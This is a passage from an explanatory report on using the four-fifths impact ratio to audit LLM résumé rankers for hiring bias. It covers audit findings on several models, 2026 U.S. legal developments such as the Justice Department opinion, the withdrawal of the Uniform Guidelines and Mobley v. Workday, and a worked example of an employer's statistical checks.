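| Claude 3 Haiku, men's and women's names | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, Black and Asian applicants | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

These estimates are rough because LLM scores may not follow a bell curve and an employer's applicants may be more or less varied than the audit's. They still change the order of the results. GPT-3.5 has a better ratio than Llama-3.1-8B in the audit because it accepted almost everyone, but it has a worse ratio at every cutoff in the table. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women, the only result that failed in that study, would pass if the model selected half of the women. GPT-4o's ratio for Black and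 Asian applicants passes in Eightfold's audit but would fail at all three cutoffs.

The finding that names indicating race have little effect on current models depends least on the choice of cutoff. Vohra and Ravikiran measured an advantage of 0.04 standard deviations for Black candidates, which would give white candidates a ratio of about 0.90 even if only 1% of Black candidates went forward. The preference for women is probably also real, since several studies with different designs found it, but its size varies too much to say whether a given model would pass. Rozado's average gap of 0.09 standard deviations would lower men's ratio to 0.78, below four-fifths, if 1% of women went forward.

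Other results depend on the test or the cutoff. Bloomberg's finding about software engineers and all its findings about GPT-4 fail Lerner's significance test. The racial gap among the Texas teachers changes direction depending on the cutoff. None of these audits counted who reached the top 1% when a current model ranked real applicants for a single job.

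## What a ratio below 0.8 means in law in late 2026

In the largest recent name-swap audit, Claude 3 Haiku selected men at 0.79 times the rate of women. In December 2026, the same ratio among an employer's own applicants would not by itself violate federal law. This was also true in 1978, because federal agencies wrote the four-fifths rule as a guide to their own enforcement. For most of the rule's history, a low ratio could prompt a federal investigation, but now a private plaintiff or a state agency is much more likely to use it.

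### The Justice Department's opinion

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order's main objection, as quoted by the Justice Department, is that such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. This describes the four-fifths rule poorly, because the rule allows a gap of up to a fifth and treats a larger one only as grounds for an initial inference.

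In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. On June 9 the office answered that they were not. The office advises the executive branch, and agencies normally follow its opinions, but it can't bind a court.

The office argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer who may be liable for the gap alone has a reason to watch applicants' race and adjust its decisions until the gap closes. The office considers this race discrimination, and it says the government may not pressure employers to do what the government could not do itself.

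In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters an exam for promotion and then thrown out the results because white candidates had done much better. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. On the lieutenant's exam, the ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. The Supreme Court noted that these figures were well below the 80% standard but still ruled against the city. An employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate-impact case before it takes race into account to avoid one. A low ratio alone isn't enough, because the employer might be able to show that the exam was job related.

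If an employer audits an LLM ranker and finds a ratio of 0.70, moving one group's applicants up the list in response may give the other group a stronger legal case than the one the employer was trying to avoid. Rewording the prompt or changing the model before the next job is probably safer. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

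The office read Title VII as a way to expose practices that probably hide intentional discrimination, and it did not conclude that the statute itself is invalid. It corrected the EEOC's approach in three ways.

One correction makes the employer's defense much easier, because a practice would count as a business necessity if it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office also presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job related, but it did not discuss AI. An employer could argue that ranking 2,404 résumés with an LLM is obviously helpful. A plaintiff's best reply might be that the ranking is partly arbitrary, for instance because being first in the prompt raises a résumé's rank.

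Plaintiffs would also have to show, from the first complaint onward, that the particular practice caused the gap. But an applicant usually knows only that she was rejected. The employer or the vendor holds the scores, the cutoff and the other applicants' results, and she normally can't demand them until her complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

Under the remaining correction, the plaintiff needs specific evidence of an alternative that works equally well and causes less disparity. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the plaintiff loses. Showing less disparity may be easier with an LLM than with a written test, since an expert can run the same résumés through a second model and compare the ratios. It is much harder to show that the second model picks equally good employees.

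The office objected to the Uniform Guidelines' validation rules, in which it counted between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements depending on the type of study, and to the EEOC's separate guidelines on affirmative action. It never addressed the four-fifths rule, but its reasoning still applies there because a fixed number gives employers a target. The office's objection would cover an employer who interviews 11 people from a group instead of 10 because that lifts the group's ratio above 0.8.

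The ratio could also be used under the opinion, because the office accepts statistics as one factor in proving intentional discrimination. This includes "pattern or practice" cases, where the plaintiff tries to show that discrimination was the employer's normal practice.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is weakest on *Griggs*. The Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, which is hard to reconcile with the view that disparate impact serves only to detect intent. The Office replies that the finding was controversial, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and imposed a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be right about the company, but the Court explained its decision by saying that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

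The office has more support in recent decisions, especially *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a section of the Voting Rights Act on discriminatory results as requiring a strong inference of intentional discrimination. If the Court reads Title VII the same way, a low ratio will help a plaintiff much less than it does now.

### Withdrawing the guidelines

Federal agencies have been removing the Uniform Guidelines from their regulations. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, succeeded one of the four agencies that adopted the guidelines in 1978. On July 31, 2026, OPM issued a rule deleting its references to them. The rule was to take effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards. OPM kept the requirements that federal hiring practices be job related and based on a sound job analysis.

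The Labor Department had a different reason for dropping the guidelines. Its Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which had endorsed the 80% rule in 1974, enforced a 1965 executive order against discrimination by federal contractors, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the department's copy of the guidelines on October 26. OFCCP noted that the removal doesn't affect how other agencies interpret or apply the guidelines.

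The EEOC's copy matters most. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes the agency's plan to withdraw it in two parts. The interpretive part, which presumably includes the four-fifths rule, went straight to the final rule stage, with publication projected for November 2026 and effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent this part to the White House for review in October. The EEOC appears not to have published a final rule by early December, so the four-fifths rule was apparently still in its regulations then.

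The other part, which covers record-keeping, is only a proposal and must go through public comment. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no explanation in the agenda for treating the two parts differently. The likely reason is the limit on the agency's powers. According to the EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, Title VII lets the agency make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The rest of the guidelines are the agency's opinion of what the law requires, and an agency can generally withdraw an opinion without public comment.

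The record-keeping rules may matter more to the ratio than the rule that defines it, because calculating selection rates requires knowing how many people from each group applied. Seyfarth points out that these rules are part of the legal basis on which employers have collected applicants' race and sex. Without them, some employers will probably stop asking for this information. The agencies would also lose the clause that lets them infer adverse impact when an employer has kept no data.

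The record-keeping requirement remains in force for now. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that the White House's regulatory review office renewed its approval of the requirement on June 24, 15 days after the Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional. The approval runs through June 30, 2029. The EEOC had requested the renewal in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and nobody had commented on the request.

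### What private plaintiffs can still do

Title VII's disparate-impact provision still applies, because it is a statute and only Congress can repeal it. An applicant can still file a charge with the EEOC, wait for the notice that allows her to sue, and go to court without the agency's support. She probably won't get that support, because the EEOC has said it will reduce its reliance on disparate-impact theories as far as possible, according to Seyfarth. She or her lawyers will have to pay for the statistical analysis that a federal investigation might have provided.

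Courts never had to follow the four-fifths rule, so its withdrawal may change less in court than in companies' compliance departments. A judge who wants to mention the rule can still cite *Ricci*.

The loss of the guidelines may hurt employers more than plaintiffs. The guidelines explained how to validate a selection procedure, and courts had long accepted that method as a way to prove business necessity. Whether courts will continue to accept it is an open question, according to National Law Review. An employer that discards its validation studies could face a judge who still expects to see them.

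Men and white applicants can bring these claims too. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects some scholars' view that disparate-impact law protects only minorities and women. It relies partly on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that majority-group plaintiffs face no extra burden under Title VII, although that case involved intentional discrimination. The four-fifths rule also applies to every group, since it compares each one with the group that has the highest selection rate. Claims by men could matter for LLMs, since audits of recent models have found preferences for women more often than for men.

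A plaintiff with good name-swap evidence might not need a disparate-impact claim. If a model ranks the same résumé lower under a Black woman's name, the plaintiff can argue that two equally qualified people were treated differently. Title VII also forbids different treatment because of race or sex, and neither the executive order nor the opinion weakens that ban. But such claims normally require proof of motive, and it is unclear whose motive counts when a name that the recruiter never considered affects a model's ranking. An impact ratio from real applicants would be weaker evidence for this kind of claim because it doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

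### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important pending case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in northern California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

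The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs want the judge to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval to a separate age group, called a collective, which people must choose to join, and more than 15,000 have done so. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the classes and asked her to break up the collective. Breaking it up would turn the age action into individual suits (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The hearing on both motions is on March 9, 2027.

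Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments, which the court has not yet ruled on. The plaintiffs challenge Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built these features using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also says that recruiters, not Workday, decide whom to reject.

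These arguments are about statistics as much as law, and the 80% line will help with few of them. The plaintiffs first need a record of who was scored. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. According to the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 of the employers had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not. Combining the two groups of employers could hide a large effect. For example, if employers with the feature selected 10% of younger applicants and 6% of older ones, their ratio would be 0.60. If the other employers selected 10% of both age groups, and every employer drew the same mix of applicants, the ratio for all the employers together would be about 0.93.

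According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that the data it handed over contain no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyze age. An expert could estimate ages from graduation dates, but random errors in those estimates would pull the ratio toward 1, as they do when an auditor infers race from names. The four-fifths rule has no official standing for the age claim, because the Uniform Guidelines don't cover age. The June opinion doesn't cover age either, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age claims aside.

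Causation will be the hardest part to prove. Workday argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had enabled a feature. This is weak evidence for Workday, because people who got the job have no reason to join the lawsuit. It would be more useful to compare the ratios for all applicants, including those who were hired, at employers with and without the feature. If older applicants had a ratio of 0.90 without it and 0.70 with it, the feature would be a plausible cause, though the two groups of employers might differ in other ways. Comparing the same employers before and after they enabled the feature would be better. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert has declined to give an opinion on causation.

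Statistical significance, by contrast, should be easy to reach. Workday itself says the proposed classes would include millions of applicants. If the gap were statistically significant but tiny, the case would raise the question of practical significance, on which the appeals courts are divided.

The plaintiffs will also have to show that one analysis can cover thousands of jobs. An expert would probably use the Mantel–Haenszel method rather than pool all the applications. Similar ratios across employers that used the same feature would support a group lawsuit. If the ratios ranged from 0.60 to 1.40, that would greatly strengthen Workday's argument that each job needs its own trial. Fetch probably needs a separate calculation because it searches people who applied for other jobs, so the denominator would have to be everyone it could have found.

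### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including the impact ratios, and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

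Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio, based on scoring rates if the tool gives scores, but it doesn't set a minimum, such as 0.8, or use a significance test. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without violating the law. Readers will still compare the ratio with 0.8, and a plaintiff can quote it in a complaint under another law. This gives employers with a low ratio a reason to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to them.

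The city's definition makes it fairly easy for an employer to claim that its tool is not covered. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override human judgment. A company can say that its LLM's ranking is one consideration among several, and outsiders cannot check whether this is true. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, but could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many were not covered by it.

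Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement has been weak, though, as the state comptroller found in an audit published in December 2025. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

### California and other states

The 80% figure began in California in 1972, and the state may be one of the last places to keep it in law. California's regulation on employee selection has long adopted the federal Uniform Guidelines by reference, including the four-fifths rule and its exceptions. The regulation cites the 1978 version, so a federal withdrawal would not obviously remove the rule from state law.

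Since October 1, 2025, California's rules have also explicitly covered automated systems that screen or rank applicants. The rules don't require an audit, but a court or agency can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer could therefore weaken its legal position by ignoring a ratio of 0.70, or by never calculating the ratio at all. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

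Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for one. Employers must also tell applicants that they are using AI. The Act does not use the 80% line, a significance test or any other numerical threshold to define a discriminatory effect.

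New Jersey's rules on disparate impact, adopted in December 2025, cover automated hiring tools. They don't appear to set a fixed ratio or require a particular significance test, so the parties in each case would have to argue over whether the gap is large enough to show disparate impact.

Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI, as passed, required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact, without specifying a ratio or test. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, which has made Colorado's requirements harder to plan for than those of the other states.

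Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense to a discrimination claim, according to Mills. An employer whose shortlist has a ratio of 0.60 can still argue that chance or qualifications explain the disparity, or dispute how the pool was defined, but it can't blame the software.

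## Using the ratio as a first check and not as a pass mark

An employer who wants to find a shortlist like that before a plaintiff does can start with the impact ratio and investigate further if it is low. The EEOC and several research groups have published most of the steps. The order of the steps, the use of recruiters' logs to set the cutoff, and the rule for clearing a ranker are a synthesis and have no official standing.

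Suppose an insurance company has an LLM rank applicants for ten jobs: claims handler, call-center agent and eight small specialist positions. Each applicant belongs to group A or group B and has reported which one.

### Fixing the plan in advance

The company first decides what counts as selection. Its logs show that recruiters usually open about the first tenth of a list, so it counts the top 10% as selected. For the claims job it will also report the ratio for the first 25 and first 200 places, but it won't use those figures to decide the result. Before calculating anything, it writes down these choices and the significance test it will use.

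Without such a plan, the company could keep changing the calculation until the ranker looked fair. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that changing only how they evaluated a model could produce large differences in a fairness measure. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how an analyst can reach an acceptable result by trying different groups with the same measure or by switching measures. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, recommend that companies commit to a testing procedure in advance and record every analysis they run.

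### Three possible results

The company then calculates a ratio for each job, using the method in the EEOC's questions and answers on the *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*. It adds a 95% confidence interval and the p-value from Fisher's exact test.

| Job | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio for B | 95% interval | p-value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims handler | 72 of 600 | 28 of 400 | 0.58 | 0.38 to 0.89 | 0.01 | Flag |
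| Call-center agent | 306 of 3,000 | 294 of 3,000 | 0.96 | 0.83 to 1.12 | 0.64 | No flag |
| Eight specialist jobs | 54 of 480 | 26 of 320 | 0.72 | 0.46 to 1.13 | 0.15 | Too few data |

Each specialist job had ten places and 100 applicants, 60 from A and 40 from B. Six shortlists had seven people from A and three from B, and the other two had six from A and four from B. A single 7–3 split has a p-value of 0.74, so the company combines the eight jobs with the Mantel–Haenszel method, which also gives the p-value in the last row. None of the eight shortlists favors B, so the combined figure isn't the result of gaps in opposite directions cancelling out.

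A job gets a flag if its ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The claims job qualifies, since its p-value of 0.01 is below the Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 0.017. The interval reaches 0.89, so the true ratio may be above 0.8, but a flag only leads to more checking. *AgentFairBench* likewise treats its one ratio below 0.8 as a screening statistic, not a finding of adverse impact.

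Clearing a ranker ends the inquiry, so it should require stronger evidence. The company reports no flag only if the ratio's whole interval is above 0.8, whichever group is the benchmark. The call-center job meets this standard because B's ratio is probably at least 0.83 and A's is probably at least 0.89.

Any other result counts as too little data. The agencies also declined to infer adverse impact from very small numbers, but an employer can easily mistake the lack of a finding for a clean result. Suppose a shortlist of 100 splits 50–50 between two groups of 500 applicants. The ratio is 1.00, but the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.45. When a tenth of applicants are selected, two equal-sized groups with equal selection rates need about 280 selections in total for the whole interval to be above 0.8. Most single jobs will therefore stay unresolved until the company has more data.

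Wilson and colleagues estimated that between 54.1% and 56.7% of the rankings they studied would have a ratio below 0.8. This interval accounts only for chance. A larger sample of the same kind would not reduce the remaining uncertainty, which they attributed to a lack of knowledge about how résumé screening works in practice.

A ranker can meet the four-fifths rule and still have a small gap that is statistically significant in a large sample. The company should still report that gap. If the ranker passes nearly everyone, the company should also compare rejection rates.

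### Counting the people affected

Bommasani and colleagues reported how many more applications the software would have recommended if it had selected every group at the rate of the most-selected group. For the claims job, the shortlist included 28 people from B. At A's rate of 12%, it would have included 48, so the shortfall was 20.

That calculation adds places to the shortlist. If the company can consider only 100 people, equal rates would move 12 places from A to B, giving B 40. The company should report both figures, because the first measures B's lost opportunities and the second measures what would change on a list of the same length.

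### After a flag

The company next tries to find out why the claims ranking favors A, starting with a name-swap audit of 200 résumés. Suppose the model selects only the copy with A's name for 11 résumés and only the copy with B's name for 9. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.65, so the audit shows no sign that names explain the ratio of 0.58.

The company then compares the applicants the model ranked high with those it ranked low and finds that 300 of the 600 applicants from A have a university degree, which the job posting didn't ask for, compared with 75 of the 400 from B. In both groups, the model selected 20% of applicants with a degree and 4% of those without one. That makes 72 selections from A (60 with a degree and 12 without) and 28 from B (15 with and 13 without), so the difference in degrees accounts for the whole gap in selection rates.

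*PopResume* (2026) treats this as a question about causes. A disparity may arise through qualifications the job needs or through a route the law does not permit, and the impact ratio can't distinguish between the two. Even after finding the degree preference, the company still has to learn whether a degree makes someone better at handling claims, much as Duke Power had to justify its high school requirement in *Griggs*.

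The EEOC and its partner agencies said in their questions and answers that an employer can't rely on unsupported claims that a procedure is valid, so a vendor's assurance would not be enough. They also warned that studies begun just before a lawsuit had seldom been adequate, and said that a merely rational connection between the procedure and the job was not enough. The Office of Legal Counsel now takes nearly the opposite position, so how much evidence the company needs depends on whether a court accepts its 2026 opinion.

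The agencies also let employers switch to a procedure without adverse impact instead of validating the original one. The company could rewrite the prompt to score only the requirements in the posting, then test the new version on applicants it hasn't used before. Running a name-swap audit before checking job-relatedness is this report's suggestion, not a federal requirement.

### Would another measure be a better trigger?

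The ratio is one of several ways to express the same gap. The table compares five of them on the insurance company's data. In the claims job, the first 25 places went to 19 people from A and 6 from B, and the first 200 places went to 140 people from A and 60 from B.

| Shortlist | Impact ratio | Difference in rates (percentage points) | Odds ratio | Score gap | Shortfall at A's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
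| Claims, first 25 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 7 |
| Claims, first 100 | 0.58 | 5.0 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 20 |
| Claims, first 200 | 0.64 | 8.3 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 33 |
| Call center, first 600 | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 12 |
| Specialists, first 10 for each job | 0.72 | 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 10 |

At the main cutoffs, the claims job has the largest disparity and the call center the smallest by each of the first four measures. By the shortfall, the call center has a larger disparity than the specialist jobs because it had more applicants. The shortfall is useful for deciding which flagged job to fix first, but using it to flag jobs would penalize large employers for gaps that chance could easily produce.

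On the tightest shortlist, the ratio shows a large disparity, but the difference in rates is under two points, so someone using the Labor Department's 2020 scale would again dismiss it. With only 25 places, the difference isn't statistically significant either. The odds ratio is close to the impact ratio when few people are selected, but the two diverge as selection rates rise. If an employer selects 60% of A and 50% of B, the impact ratio is 0.83 and the odds ratio is 0.67. Applying the 0.8 line to odds would therefore make the test much stricter when a large share of applicants is selected.

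The score gap hardly changes across the three claims shortlists because the scores in the example follow a bell curve. That makes it the best of these measures for comparing two models at different cutoffs. Black, Gillis and Hall note that it is also the traditional measure in fair lending for continuous outcomes such as interest rates, while the impact ratio is the measure for approvals. But the gap alone doesn't show how many applicants a given cutoff excludes, so the impact ratio is still the better trigger for a closer check of a shortlist, with the score gap reported beside it.

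### The case against a threshold

Watkins and colleagues object to treating an enforcement guide as a general definition, and they trace how rewording turned one into the other. The regulation describes what certain federal agencies will generally regard as evidence. When a programmer leaves out the mention of the agencies, the ratio appears to define disparate impact. Replacing "selection" with "positive outcome" extends it from hiring to any decision, including those about loans or bail.

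Watkins and colleagues surveyed fairness toolkits that had at least 600,000 downloads by February 2022. Aequitas gave a "pass" to ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, even for measures the federal rule never covered, such as false positive rates. Pymetrics described 0.80 in its toolkit as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforced. Fairlearn, the most downloaded toolkit, suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a user who looked for one and took 80% from IBM's toolkit.

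Watkins and colleagues are right that a pass from such software has no legal force. But the agencies meant the ratio only to prompt further questions, and the insurance company uses it that way. They leave enforcement aside and consider only the courts, so their argument doesn't count against using the ratio as a first check. They also go too far in calling the metric irrelevant to a court's finding, since the Supreme Court cited the 80% standard in *Ricci* when it described the adverse impact as significant.

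The argument that the ratio is only a first check is weaker when an employer tests its own software. A federal investigator who saw a low ratio could demand records, but a manager who sees a high one may look no further. Wilson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that an LLM is in practice considered fair if most of its ratios are between 0.8 and 1. As long as people read the ratio that way, developers have a reason to aim for that range.

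### Building a model to reach 0.8

A biased ranker can reach 0.8 on test data by luck. In the earlier example with 100 places, a ranker with a true ratio of 0.70 passed the four-fifths test about 24% of the time. If a developer tries five equally biased prompts, each on a new pool of résumés, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%. Testing all five on the same résumés would lower that chance, because their errors would tend to coincide, but the developer's choice would still depend partly on luck.

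Black, Gillis and Hall showed this with models trained to equalize selection rates between men and women. They randomly split Boston mortgage data into training and test sets ten times. Logistic regression had an average gap of about 20 percentage points, twice that of the other three types of model. On its best split the gap was only 6.7 points, which made it look like the fairest of the four, so a company that reported only that split would have recommended the model with the largest average gap.

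A good result can also fail to hold for new applicants. When the researchers trained and tested logistic regression in one Boston county, the gap was 8.7 points, but in a more rural area nearby it was 30.6 points. These were small statistical models making predictions about loans, so the figures don't carry over to LLMs, but an employer who tunes a prompt on last year's applicants runs the same kind of risk.

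*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) gives the extreme example of a rule that selects exactly the right people in the existing data but then selects every later applicant. Such a rule would be useless to the employer. The usual protection is to test the model on data that nobody used to build or choose it. For the insurance company, that means setting aside some claims applicants before anyone starts rewriting the prompt.

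Changing the training data has had modest effects. Hickman and colleagues trained models to predict an employer's past screening decisions, then added successful Black and Hispanic applicants until all groups had equal selection rates in the training data. When half of applicants were selected, the most accurate model's ratio for Black and white applicants rose from 0.72 to 0.75, still below four-fifths, and its accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%.

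They also trained models on data in which Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded 1.4 times as often as white ones. Among models that used only questionnaires, this raised the average Black–white ratio from 0.69 to 0.84. Average accuracy fell from 56.8% to 54.4%, while a model that rejected everyone would have been right 50.6% of the time. On average, then, these models passed the four-fifths rule but predicted very little. Accuracy here means agreement with the employer's earlier decisions, and the researchers had no data on job performance. A model that departs from biased decisions might be less accurate by this measure and still choose better employees.

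Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, they argue that many different models can predict equally well, so a model with a disparate impact almost always has a less discriminatory alternative that performs as well. The two positions are compatible, because Hickman and colleagues tested one technique on one employer's data, and a wider search might have found something better. Even when an alternative exists, a developer may not be able to identify it from a limited sample.

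Pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model before use, and outside researchers confirmed that the seven models they inspected were trained with constraints against adverse impact. In the company's records, Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they tested. A passing ratio during development therefore does not replace checking the ratio again on actual applicants.

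### What an employer may change

The quickest way to raise the ratio in the claims job would be to move 12 people from B onto the shortlist and 12 from A off it. Section 2000e-2(l) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011) makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cutoffs for them or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It is unclear from the text whether an LLM's ranking of résumés is such a test, but an employer would be unwise to assume that it isn't. The same problem would arise if an employer used FA\*IR to build a shortlist with a minimum number of people from B, rather than to check an existing shortlist.

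In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court (2009) reasoned from this ban that if an employer can't rescore a test by race, it can't take the larger step of discarding the results to get a different racial distribution unless it has a strong basis in evidence. The Court also stressed that the firefighters had spent time and money preparing under rules the city had announced.

The Court gave employers more freedom before a test is in use, writing that Title VII doesn't stop them from considering how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity, regardless of race. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) applies this to screening algorithms. Applicants don't study for an algorithm, and it is designed before any hiring decision, so the paper argues that an employer may adjust the algorithm's settings or training to get a more representative group of qualified candidates. Hickman and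 colleagues also expected changes before training to be lawful, but thought that giving the finished model applicants' race or sex was probably illegal.

Others read *Ricci* as a larger obstacle. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) describes it as part of a broader shift toward the view that government should stop classifying people by race or sex at all. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) reports that the case led some researchers to conclude that correcting an algorithm's bias after the fact might be illegal.

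The Office of Legal Counsel objects even to race-neutral changes, and under that view it would be legally risky to search among prompts for the one with the highest impact ratio. But the authorities it cites do not settle the question. One is a passage in *Louisiana v. Callais* about decisions by government actors, and another is a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. The design passage in *Ricci* comes from a majority opinion about Title VII itself, so it seems the better guide for a private employer, at least until a court rules on the question.

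Legal authorities also disagree over who has to look for the alternative. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some lower courts after *Griggs* treated this search as part of the employer's burden. In 1989 the Supreme Court made it harder for plaintiffs to show an alternative. In 1991 Congress restored the law on that point to what it had been the day before that decision, but did not specify what that law was. The Office of Legal Counsel puts the burden on the plaintiff.

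It still isn't safe to stop measuring. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion doesn't give employers blanket permission to end statistical monitoring of selection tools. The insurance company would probably be safest leaving the finished claims list alone and changing the prompt before the next vacancy. Its best reason for dropping the degree preference would be that claims handlers don't need a degree, which doesn't depend on anyone's race. An opponent could still point out that the company looked for a reason only after seeing the ratio.
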